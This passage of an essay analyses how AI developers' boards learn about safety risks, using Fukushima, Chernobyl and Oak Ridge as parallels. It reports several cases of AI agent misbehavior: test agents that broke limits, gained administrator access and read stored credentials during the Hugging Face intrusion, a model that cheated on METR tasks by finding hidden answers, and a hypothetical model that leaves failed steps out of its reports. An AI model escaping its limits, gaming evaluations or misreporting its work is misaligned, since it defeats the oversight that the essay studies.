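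Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests. This is the best evidence that an AI developer can act on test results without an accident, as a refiner does when it keeps a unit shut because of an inspection. But the decision came about two months after the Hugging Face attack, so it does not show that OpenAI would have done the same without a recent incident.

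When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC in September, he also became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. The timing suggests a connection between the appointment and the summer's events, but that is an inference.

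These are substantial changes for events that hurt nobody, and they weaken the claim that AI boards will learn nothing until people die. But the changes may not last, because even a fatal accident made a coal mine safer for only about five years, and AI developers are under pressure to release new models every few months.

The intrusions did less to bring in outside investigators than BP's accident did. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR, a research group, access to records from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. OpenAI set a narrower period for its outside reviewers. But Anthropic set an initial term of eight weeks, which can be extended only if both sides agree, whereas the Chemical Safety Board could continue investigating BP without the company's agreement.

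In the United States, no standing body with similar powers investigates AI accidents. State attorneys general can compel evidence, and Pardesi and Dey reported that by early August a group of Republican attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about Hugging Face. But a prosecutor is trying to establish whether a company broke the law, and staff who fear a lawsuit have a reason to say as little as possible. Madsen recommended that accident investigations focus more on what happened and less on punishing people, which is easier for a body that cannot impose fines.

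### How nuclear operators manage without accidents

Few boards in high-hazard industries have a recent disaster of their own to learn from. By Madsen's figures, an average mine has a fatal accident about once every 250 years, so it spends about 2% of its time within five years of one. Nuclear operators have even fewer large accidents. If boards needed disasters to stay informed, nearly all of them would be uninformed nearly all the time, and the boards of AI developers would be no different.

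The nuclear industry learned to use precursors, smaller events that could have led to a disaster, after missing an important one. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so it wasn't seriously damaged. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his colleagues to warn other plants, but they had not done so by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

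Since 1979, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated how close events at American reactors came to damaging the core. It classes an event as a precursor if the chance of damage was at least 1 in a million, and tells Congress about any with a chance of 1 in 1,000 or more. This makes it harder to treat a lucky escape as a success, because the estimate describes what could have followed. Blandford and May's *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* also credits two private bodies, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, with an important part in learning from accidents. These bodies let operators hear about each other's problems without waiting for a public announcement.

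AI developers could copy much of this. An industry body that had received Anthropic's findings on July 27 could have passed them on that day to every developer that used Irregular. It would have helped more in May, if somebody had been checking the tests by then.

Estimates of how close an incident came to disaster would be harder for AI developers to copy. Nuclear engineers can work out how likely a stuck valve is to lead to a melted core because they know the steps in between and how often each safeguard fails. There is no agreed list of the steps by which an agent breaking into a website could lead to a catastrophe. A director who receives a count of containment failures can see whether it is rising, but nobody can yet tell them how close each failure came to causing a catastrophe.

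Some of the feared harms would also leave no chance to improve afterwards. Coal mines became safer after fatal accidents because most reopened and their managers could change how they worked. Christiano wrote of a possible "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI. If such a harm is possible, directors have to prevent the first one, and near misses are the only experience they can learn from.

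## When the evidence of risk is itself disputed

Experts disagree about whether AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, and those who think it could disagree about how soon. This seems to clearly distinguish AI developers from high-hazard industries. Everyone at a refinery knows that gasoline vapor explodes, so a director who hears about a leak does not have to ask whether leaks are dangerous. At an AI developer, a manager can defend holding back a warning on the grounds that nobody has shown it to be true.

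### Three kinds of dispute

People can dispute whether a harm is possible, how likely it is, or whether a test measures it. Suppose researchers at an AI developer warn that a new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and three managers have to decide whether to tell the board.

The head of research doubts that any model could do this, because the hard part is the laboratory work. She doesn't want to alarm directors about something that may be impossible, so she waits for a study. The head of product thinks it is possible but very unlikely. His staff's estimates differ widely, so he wants a better number before he takes up the board's time. The head of testing distrusts the test, because the model's good answers to written questions may not mean it could guide someone through an experiment. He orders a harder test.

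All three are behaving as careful scientists would, and any of them may be right. Meanwhile, the board hears nothing, and the company carries on as if somebody had ruled the danger out. The researchers have no decision to object to, because nobody has rejected the warning. The wait can go on indefinitely, since a new study or test usually raises more questions.

Some industrial dangers were clearer than those of AI. Nobody at Pike River disputed that methane explodes. But estimates within NASA of the shuttle's failure rate differed by a factor of a thousand, and one nuclear company had been waiting almost three years to find out whether a danger was real when the disaster happened.

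### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out its power, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since spring 2008 of a calculation that a tsunami could reach about that height.

The calculation used a July 2002 forecast by a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. The Headquarters put the chance of a large, tsunami-producing earthquake along the trench off northeastern Japan at about 20% within 30 years. It thought one could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. Five months earlier, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published a method for working out how high a tsunami nuclear plants should prepare for. The method assumed that no such earthquake would start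 off Fukushima. TEPCO used it and prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 meters.

The Tokyo High Court's judgment in a later lawsuit, published by the Courts of Japan, shows that all three kinds of dispute were present:

- **Whether it was possible.** In a 2004 survey, seismologists gave an average weight of 60% to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench and 40% to the view that it could not happen off Fukushima. The Headquarters graded its own confidence in the location and the probability as C, on a scale from A to D.
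- **How likely it was.** A 20% chance in 30 years is about 1 in 135 a year for the whole trench. TEPCO's provisional figure for a tsunami reaching the 13-meter-high ground at one reactor was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. These are different events, so both numbers could be right, but either one alone would give a director a very different impression.
- **Whether the calculation measured it.** The engineers had borrowed a model of an 1896 earthquake farther north, and admitted that seismology gave no particular reason for using it off Fukushima.

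The calculation gave a height of 15.7 meters (52 feet) at the southern end of the site, where four reactors stood on ground 10 meters high. On June 10, 2008, the engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. They told him that the forecast lacked clear grounds but that they could not dismiss it scientifically. They also said that experts involved in the regulator's review wanted it included. On July 31, Muto decided to ask the society to study the forecast and to keep the existing design height until the study was finished.

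Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, used court testimony to describe how the engineers reacted to the decision. One said he "lost heart". Another expected the study to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, and their group manager saw the decision as "buying time". A senior manager who had opposed building defenses against a 15.7-meter tsunami admitted to prosecutors that he had no particular scientific grounds.

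TEPCO did have reasons to wait. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), an American study, reports TEPCO staff as saying that there was no record of an earthquake that large off Fukushima and that neither the society nor government agencies assumed one there. These were good reasons for a study but weaker ones for leaving the plant unchanged in the meantime. A director who weighted the two camps of seismologists as the survey did would have discounted the forecast risk off Fukushima by 40%, whereas TEPCO, by keeping the old design height, in effect treated it as zero.

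The study also delayed any work to protect the plant. In July 2009, the group manager consulted a colleague in another engineering group about such work. The colleague asked whether he could expect busy manufacturers to start before the water level was determined. The group manager had to agree, because Muto had referred that question to the society. TEPCO staff expected the society's review to run from 2009 to 2012, with a new method to follow in 2013.

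The National Research Council found TEPCO's lack of urgency about the tsunami risk puzzling. The company could have raised its emergency generators or sealed doorways without building a huge sea wall, although these measures might not have been enough. It was already improving its earthquake defenses after a 2007 earthquake disrupted another of its plants. That contrast fits the evidence that companies learn more from their own accidents than from forecasts.

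Muto, who had become a director in June 2008, told Ichiro Takekuro, a vice-president and board member, about the estimate in early August. The warning came with a reason not to act on it yet. According to the Supreme Court of Japan (2025), Takekuro heard that a calculation had given a high water level, that parts of the forecast were unclear, and that TEPCO would ask the society to study it and build defenses according to the result.

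TEPCO also tried to influence how certain the evidence looked. On March 3, 2011, its representatives asked government officials to change the wording of a new forecast so that it would not suggest that huge tsunamis had struck the area repeatedly. Okuyama recounts that a revised draft on March 8, three days before the tsunami, included a sentence about insufficient data.

### What the courts made of the forecast

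Japanese judges have disagreed about the forecast too. Fortune (2022) reported that in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ruled in a case brought by TEPCO's shareholders, ordering four former executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen (about $97 billion) for failing to prepare for a tsunami. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the shareholders argued that measures such as putting an emergency power source on higher ground could have prevented the disaster, while the executives replied that the studies were not credible.

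The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, ruling that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The court held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures, as MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reported. The shareholders said they would appeal.

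Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro on criminal charges. It saw no good reason to reject the lower courts' view that the forecast did not show a realistic possibility of a tsunami above the 10-meter ground. The prosecution had not shown that TEPCO could have finished defenses such as a sea wall in time, so the executives' guilt depended on whether they should have shut the plant down. The lower court had reasoned that a company with a legal duty to supply electricity needs strong evidence before taking such a drastic step.

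It is easy to judge the executives unfairly in hindsight. The 2011 earthquake was magnitude 9.0, far larger than the Headquarters had forecast, so the estimated tsunami height was close to the real one partly by luck. But a parliamentary inquiry in 2012 rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster and concluded that managers and regulators had "deliberately postponed" decisions, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). The inquiry could reasonably apply a lower standard than the courts because it was not deciding whether anyone should go to prison or pay damages.

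Supreme Court Justice Koichi Kusano separated the duty to act from the duty to report. He agreed with the acquittals but wrote that TEPCO should have promptly told the regulator about the 15.7-meter estimate, even though experts did not fully accept the forecast. TEPCO took more than two years and ten months to report it, and did so four days before the tsunami. Kusano thought an earlier report might have led the regulator to order defenses, and that the reactors might then have been shut down when the wave came. He conceded that such an order was uncertain.

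Boards can require less evidence for reporting a risk than for acting on it. Shutting a nuclear plant requires strong evidence because it is so expensive, but reporting an estimate costs almost nothing. TEPCO's managers may have been right that the evidence was too weak to justify a shutdown and still wrong to delay reporting the estimate.

### One test with three answers

Disputes about AI often concern whether a test measures the danger. For example, on June 26, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the research group METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about ten hours. It is not a measure of how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring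 Rules* (2026) explained.

The model often cheated, for example by finding hidden answers instead of solving the task. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts. The last column shows what a director might conclude from each figure alone.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimate | 95% range | A director's likely conclusion |
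|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model is good but not exceptional, and there is nothing new to decide |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It can do nearly two weeks of work, so the board should ask for a closer look |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not a reliable measurement | It can do nearly seven weeks of work and may soon replace researchers, so the board should consider a pause |

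Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. An earlier METR evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, gave a single estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Directors used to reports like that might not think to ask how the testers reached a single number for the new model.

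A director who saw all three figures would learn that the test could not measure the model's ability, and why. She would also learn how often the model cheated, which may matter more than any estimate. The scoring rules suit different questions. A company deciding what work to give the model needs to know what it can do within the rules, so it should count cheating as failure. If the company is worried about what the model could achieve by breaking the rules, some of the cheating is evidence of ability.

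METR considered none of the figures robust, but it still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the Critical level for self-improvement, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgement on other test results and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A board could act on that judgement, provided it knew that OpenAI had supplied the other test results. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, although METR wrote that the company's review had not changed any of its conclusions.

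METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misbehavior, because this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. That inference was reasonable for work that OpenAI was monitoring, but the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack ran without chain-of-thought monitors. A director reading METR's post in June would have needed to ask how much of its work OpenAI monitored.

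### Acting before the doubt is settled

AI developers have sometimes handled doubt more cautiously than TEPCO, which kept its old assumption while it waited for a study that was still unfinished when the tsunami came. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or similar weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but no longer could, so it applied the stricter safeguards.

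OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026. Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and confirmed in September that the model had reached that level. If it had waited for confirmation, that work would have gone on for several more weeks without those controls.

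The stricter safeguards let Anthropic release Opus 4 on schedule, so caution required fairly little sacrifice. Neither case shows what a developer would do if its only safe option were to abandon a valuable model on disputed evidence. A threshold can also leave much room for judgement. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Directors would want to know how close the model came to the threshold and whether any testers disagreed.

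According to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and companies must show that they meet it. AI developers mostly govern themselves, so the same company may write the threshold, run the test and decide what to do about an unclear result. Fukushima shows that outside rules are not enough, since TEPCO had a regulator and still did not report its estimate for almost three years.

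### How far apart the experts are

Christiano, now a member of the SSC, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said he gave these numbers to show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and did not claim to have a model that produces precise estimates.

Many other experts are worried, though not always about the same thing. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. The experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, assuming companies and governments carried on as they were. Among the five most severe risks, the highest reported figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

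A catastrophe in this survey could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The Tokyo court's 2022 damages award came close to the financial threshold, so an expert could expect a catastrophe by this definition without expecting anything like what Christiano fears. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

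*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, argues for treating AI more like electricity or the internet. They expect it to change society greatly, but over decades, because organizations adopt new tools slowly and people can keep control of how they use them. They reject a sudden leap to uncontrollable superintelligence, and would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict the technology based on speculative forecasts. The essay came out before the intrusions of 2026, which showed that developers could lose control of agents during tests. But Hugging Face stopped its intruders with ordinary security work, which fits the essay's emphasis on resilience.

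A director can see that the subject belongs on the agenda without deciding who is right. Someone who gives Christiano's estimate only a 1 in 10 chance of being sound, and assumes the risk is otherwise zero, would still put the risk at 1.5% over three years (0.1 × 15%). That is 15 times the chance of core damage at which American nuclear regulators report an event to Congress. But the same arithmetic could make almost any frightening claim look urgent, and critics reply that nobody has a sound basis for the 15%. The calculation is more useful for deciding what a board should discuss than how much it should spend.

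### What a board can decide

Some people would conclude that boards should leave technical disputes to technical staff. Part-time directors can't judge a tsunami model or a scoring rule, and may side with whoever sounds most confident. Okuyama's account of TEPCO supports this concern, since it describes managers who knew little about tsunamis overruling the engineers who studied them. A board that tried to settle the science would probably have done worse.

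The board could have left the seismologists' dispute unsettled and still asked what each camp believed, how long the study would take, and which tsunami height TEPCO should assume until then. That last question is about whether the engineers had to show that a 15.7-meter tsunami could happen or the nuclear division had to show that it could not. Deciding how much risk a company should run while experts disagree is a normal part of a director's job.

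The burden of proof cannot always fall on those who think an operation is safe. Nobody can prove that an AI model is harmless, so a board that demanded proof would never approve a release, and managers would soon learn to leave doubts out of their papers. A more practical rule is to require stronger evidence for more expensive responses. A credible warning should be reported to the board even if experts dispute it. Cheap precautions, such as extra monitoring or watertight doors, need somewhat more evidence, and a long shutdown needs much more.

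A board can also set a date by which it will decide with whatever evidence it has. A deadline matters more for AI than it did at Fukushima, because a company would probably replace an AI model long before a three-year study of it ended.

Directors don't have time for every technical argument. They need to hear, preferably from both sides, about those in which the two sides recommend different actions. At TEPCO, Takekuro heard about the tsunami estimate in August 2008 from Muto, who had already decided to wait.

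## When security rules keep safety information in compartments

Directors can hear both sides of a dispute only if both sides have seen the evidence, and an AI developer's security rules may prevent that. Compartmentalization, which gives each person access only to the information their task requires, makes secrets harder to steal. It can also stop a safety researcher from seeing a test result, or stop the person who has the result from discussing it with her.

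### What a thief would want

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the finished model. The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about how to protect them. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial one because the thief could use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

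Training methods are harder to protect than weights. A file of weights can take up terabytes, so a company can watch for someone copying it, but a researcher can give away a method in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a second RAND study, lists 44 ways to steal weights or methods. The experts consulted for the study worried most about people, including employees who reveal something by accident. Stolen methods are valuable because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

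Both studies recommend giving fewer people access. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any year, whether by mistake, through a stolen password or on purpose. If 1,000 people know it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If 50 people know it, the chance is 4.9%. Differences like this are why security staff care so much about how many people have access. But letting ten safety researchers join the 50 would add fairly little risk, raising the chance of a leak to 5.8%.

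### Information tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its control of sensitive information and was vetting staff more closely. Its sources were unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The changes reportedly sped up after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model that January, allegedly trained with data from ChatGPT. OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

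The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* described a practice called "information tenting", in which employees can see only the projects they are cleared for. When OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, the people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

All three articles repeat the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another, and none of them reports whether safety staff could enter the tents. Some safety staff must eventually have had access to the o1 tent, because OpenAI published safety tests of the model when it released a preview in September 2024, but it is harder to know how early they got it.

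Later security announcements have mostly concerned the models themselves. OpenAI listed isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights for Astra in 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said two people had to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well to protect a model's weights. These measures would not stop an employee from telling a colleague about a worrying test result. It is unclear how far any of the three companies now restricts such conversations.

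### How a warning gets stuck

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security and illustrate them with an invented company. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data there, wants to know how another team's secret training method depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the other team's leader sends her a summary. At level 3, the person in charge of the compartment must authorize a "sanitized summary", and a monitoring system logs the transfer. At level 5, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the method, and a security officer reviews the summary before it leaves the building.

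A summary suits Dr. Chen because she knows exactly what to ask, but safety researchers often don't. Suppose a researcher outside a restricted project notices that the model she is testing has started to leave failed steps out of its reports. She asks whether the restricted model does the same. The project's leaders reply, truthfully, that it passed its safety tests. An engineer on the project has seen the same behavior but thinks it is a quirk, and the rules do not let him discuss it with her. The directors then read a summary that the project's leaders have cleared, and it does not mention the behavior.

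Nobody in this example wants to hide anything. The result resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, except that the company separated people on purpose.

Separation is especially harmful when a warning becomes clear only after someone compares several results. Suppose a harmless fault produces an odd result in 10% of tests, and five projects run one test each. If three teams in separate compartments get odd results, each can reasonably blame the fault and dismiss its own result. Anyone who saw all five results would look for another explanation, because the fault alone would produce three or more odd results less than 1% of the time.

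Stricter security makes comparison harder still. At level 3, a series of requests to several compartments can set off an alert because a spy would make such requests, but a safety researcher comparing five projects would make them too. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so no single reviewer could compare the projects in them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. Their level 2 includes a way for staff to report security concerns without fear of reprisal, which a company could extend to safety concerns. But the study is about preventing theft, and only one of its 20 workshop participants was an expert in AI safety.

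There is no well-known public case of security rules keeping a safety finding from an AI developer's board. The staff who missed the warning at OpenAI in May 2026, for example, had permission to see the agents' message board. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because the people who would know of one have usually promised to keep the company's secrets. For AI developers, this mechanism is still a prediction, and the better evidence comes from older secret programs.

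### What the workers at Oak Ridge did not know

During the Second World War, the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the atomic bomb. William Wilcox, a chemist who arrived in 1943, had to call uranium "Tuballoy" or risk prison, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*. Many of his fellow workers did not know what they were making.

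Richard Feynman, who later served on the Challenger commission, was then a young physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In his account, his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers wheeling around containers of uranium solution. They planned to handle the enriched uranium the same way. Too much enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, which gives off deadly radiation even if nothing explodes.

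The army officers in charge, who decided what the workers needed to know, had considered this danger. They knew how much uranium a bomb needed and believed the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, a fact that was elementary at Los Alamos, so they did not realize that a far smaller amount of uranium in solution could start a reaction.

Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the dangers to the plant's employees. According to *Richard Phillips Feynman*, a Going Postal blog post that retells the story, the army told him not to. He replied, as his superiors had advised, that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless the employees knew the dangers. The army relented, and he taught the staff how neutrons behave and how to keep the uranium apart, without having to explain how to build the bomb.

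Feynman told this as a funny story some 30 years later and may have embellished the dialogue, but the hazard was real. In 1958, enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to heavy doses of radiation.

Feynman also described what a visitor can contribute. Before he moved to Los Alamos, his group leader at Princeton sent him to Chicago to learn about the research teams' problems. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalled that one of his suggestions let a team solve in half an hour a problem it had worked on for three months. Few visitors are as able as Feynman, but an outsider can notice things that people miss after months in one compartment.

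### The reactor fault at Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The fault most relevant here was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to stop the chain reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod started down from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons, so the reaction there sped up for a moment. With nearly all the rods raised, an emergency shutdown could at first increase the reactor's power. INSAG-7, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the fault and adds that the rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

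After a 1975 accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad, new rules required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core or shut the reactor down. But staff at Chernobyl thought the limit was meant to keep power evenly spread, according to NEI Magazine, and the reactor's documents did not mention that the emergency system could raise power instead of cutting it. On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the operators went below the limit. The instruments that calculated the rod equivalent were about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update it. If the operators had known that the limit kept their emergency shutdown working, they would probably have been more careful to stay above it.

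Secrecy was only part of the problem. The Soviet authorities kept the Leningrad accident quiet, but engineers at a plant in Lithuania measured the rod fault in 1983, and the chief designer wrote to other plants about it. The operating instructions still did not change. The foreword to INSAG-7 identifies poor communication among designers, operators and regulators as a cause, and the IAEA's bulletin lists a failure to fix weaknesses that the responsible organizations had known about for years. Chernobyl therefore supports the lesson that staff who receive a rule without the reason for it may treat the rule as unimportant, which is narrower than the lesson people often draw from the accident.

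The first investigation is a closer parallel to a board. In August 1986, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking rules. The advisers found this plausible and did not try to develop other explanations. They revised their view in 1992, after reports by two Soviet committees and years of further analysis. A board that hears about an incident only from the leaders of a restricted project depends on their account in the same way.

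### State secrets and company secrets

A state can imprison people who reveal its secrets, as Wilcox knew, while an employee who breaks a company's access rules mainly risks dismissal and a lawsuit. For a board, the more important difference is who makes the rules. The managers of the Oak Ridge plants could not overrule the army, but a company's board can change the company's access rules. In Delaware, directors also have a legal right to examine the company's records for purposes related to their job. A director can insist on seeing the safety results of a project that is off limits to her, but only if she knows the project exists.

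This right belongs to directors of the company itself. Kolter and Christiano, who are on the SSC, are not on the company's board, so what they can see there depends largely on what the OpenAI Foundation has negotiated.

State and company secrecy may also become more alike. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that companies might need government help to reach the two highest security levels. At level 5, a company might share some methods only with people who hold a government clearance. Officials would then influence which directors could see those methods. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC reviewed its contract with the Pentagon. If any of that work is classified, committee members without clearance could not examine it, even if OpenAI's own rules allowed it.

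### What a board needs to know

Directors rarely need model weights or training methods, which would help a thief copy a model. They can judge how dangerous the model is from incidents, test results and overdue fixes. The table separates the two kinds of information.

| What the company has to protect | What it can tell the board |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | How many people and AI agents can reach them, and any attempts to copy them |
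| A training method | Whether the method makes the model harder to monitor or control |
| The questions in a test of dangerous capabilities | The result, how close it came to the risk threshold, and whether the testers disagreed |
| The technique an agent used to get outside its limits | When it happened, what the agent reached, and how long staff took to notice |
| The location of an unfixed security flaw | How long the fix is overdue, and the worst that could happen in the meantime |

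The Oak Ridge staff needed to know how to store uranium safely, and the army could tell them without revealing how the bomb worked. Similarly, most of the facts in the right-hand column, such as a fix being 94 days late, would tell a competitor little about how to build a model.

Training methods are the hardest case. Not For Private Gain repeats a rumor that Astra uses a new technique that makes it smarter and cheaper but harder to monitor. If that is true, the board needs to know that the company's monitors will catch less. But a competitor could learn from that warning alone that such a technique exists and works, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can easily copy some ideas once they notice them. They also list slideshows for leadership among the places where a secret method might be found. Security staff therefore have good reason to keep some facts out of papers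 that part-time directors carry between several jobs. Directors could read those facts in a secure room at the company.

If a project's leaders decide which facts are too sensitive to leave the compartment, they can withhold an embarrassing test result while sincerely believing they are protecting a secret. A head of safety with access to every compartment could decide instead. Security staff could then object to sharing particular details, but not to telling the board about the problem.

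### What the SSC can see

The agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring give the SSC's chair the right to observe meetings of the company's board. They also require OpenAI to provide the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge. But neither the contract covering this support nor the document defining the committee's authority is public. Outsiders do not know whether SSC members can enter a restricted project and question the people in it or have to rely on a summary.

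Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority, which suggests that managers have not refused its requests. The committee's power to halt a release gives managers a reason to cooperate. But his testimony shows only what happened when the committee knew what to ask for.

Access would also be of limited use without staff, and the SSC has none that are publicly known. By September 2026, the Foundation had hired people for grants and general operations but had no chief executive, according to Not For Private Gain. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the Musk trial that the Foundation had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

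Taylor's answer was about research, and a committee can oversee safety without doing research. But a few part-time directors could not compare results from a dozen restricted projects by themselves, even with permission to see them all.

Christiano at least knows the case for security well, since RAND thanked him as one of the experts who contributed to its 2024 study. That should help him judge when a manager has good reason to cite secrecy.

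### Whether the intrusions call for tighter access

The intrusions of 2026 seem to be a reason for stricter compartments. Before and during the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of its internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, such as passwords and access keys. With stricter separation, they might have found fewer. RAND's researchers also warn that an AI coding assistant with broad access could show employees information from compartments they are not supposed to see. An open internal network becomes more dangerous as companies give more work to AI agents.

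This is a strong argument for limiting what AI agents can reach. It also supports some limits on people, because an agent or a hacker with an employee's password can open everything the employee can. But employees can tell each other about an incident without access to each other's systems. Rules against discussing incidents would have slowed the chain of discoveries that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have kept those credentials out of its agents' reach and still let the team that saw the message board in May tell others about it.

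## When founders control the company

Directors who could read every restricted test result might still be unable to stop a dangerous project if someone else could replace or ignore them. Several of the leading AI developers are under founder control, meaning that founders hold enough votes or influence to outlast or overrule the board.

### How companies raise money without giving up control

When each share carries one vote, founders lose control once they have sold most of the company to investors. Supervoting shares prevent this by carrying more votes each, typically ten. If the founder's shares carry ten votes and everyone else's carry one, the founder's part of the vote is

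10*s* ÷ (10*s* + 1 − *s*)

where *s* is the fraction of the company that the founder owns. A founder with 9.1% of the company has half the votes, and one with 13% has 60%.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which limits their investors in another way. Each company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This protects directors who put safety ahead of profit from a claim that they should have put profit first. But it doesn't require them to put safety first, and in Delaware only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so the people an AI accident might harm cannot.

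A nonprofit has no shareholders. If it controls a company, it can appoint directors who do not depend on investors for their seats. State attorneys general supervise nonprofits, which allowed those of California and Delaware to negotiate with OpenAI over its restructuring.

### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Their holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to only about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly a tenth of the total.

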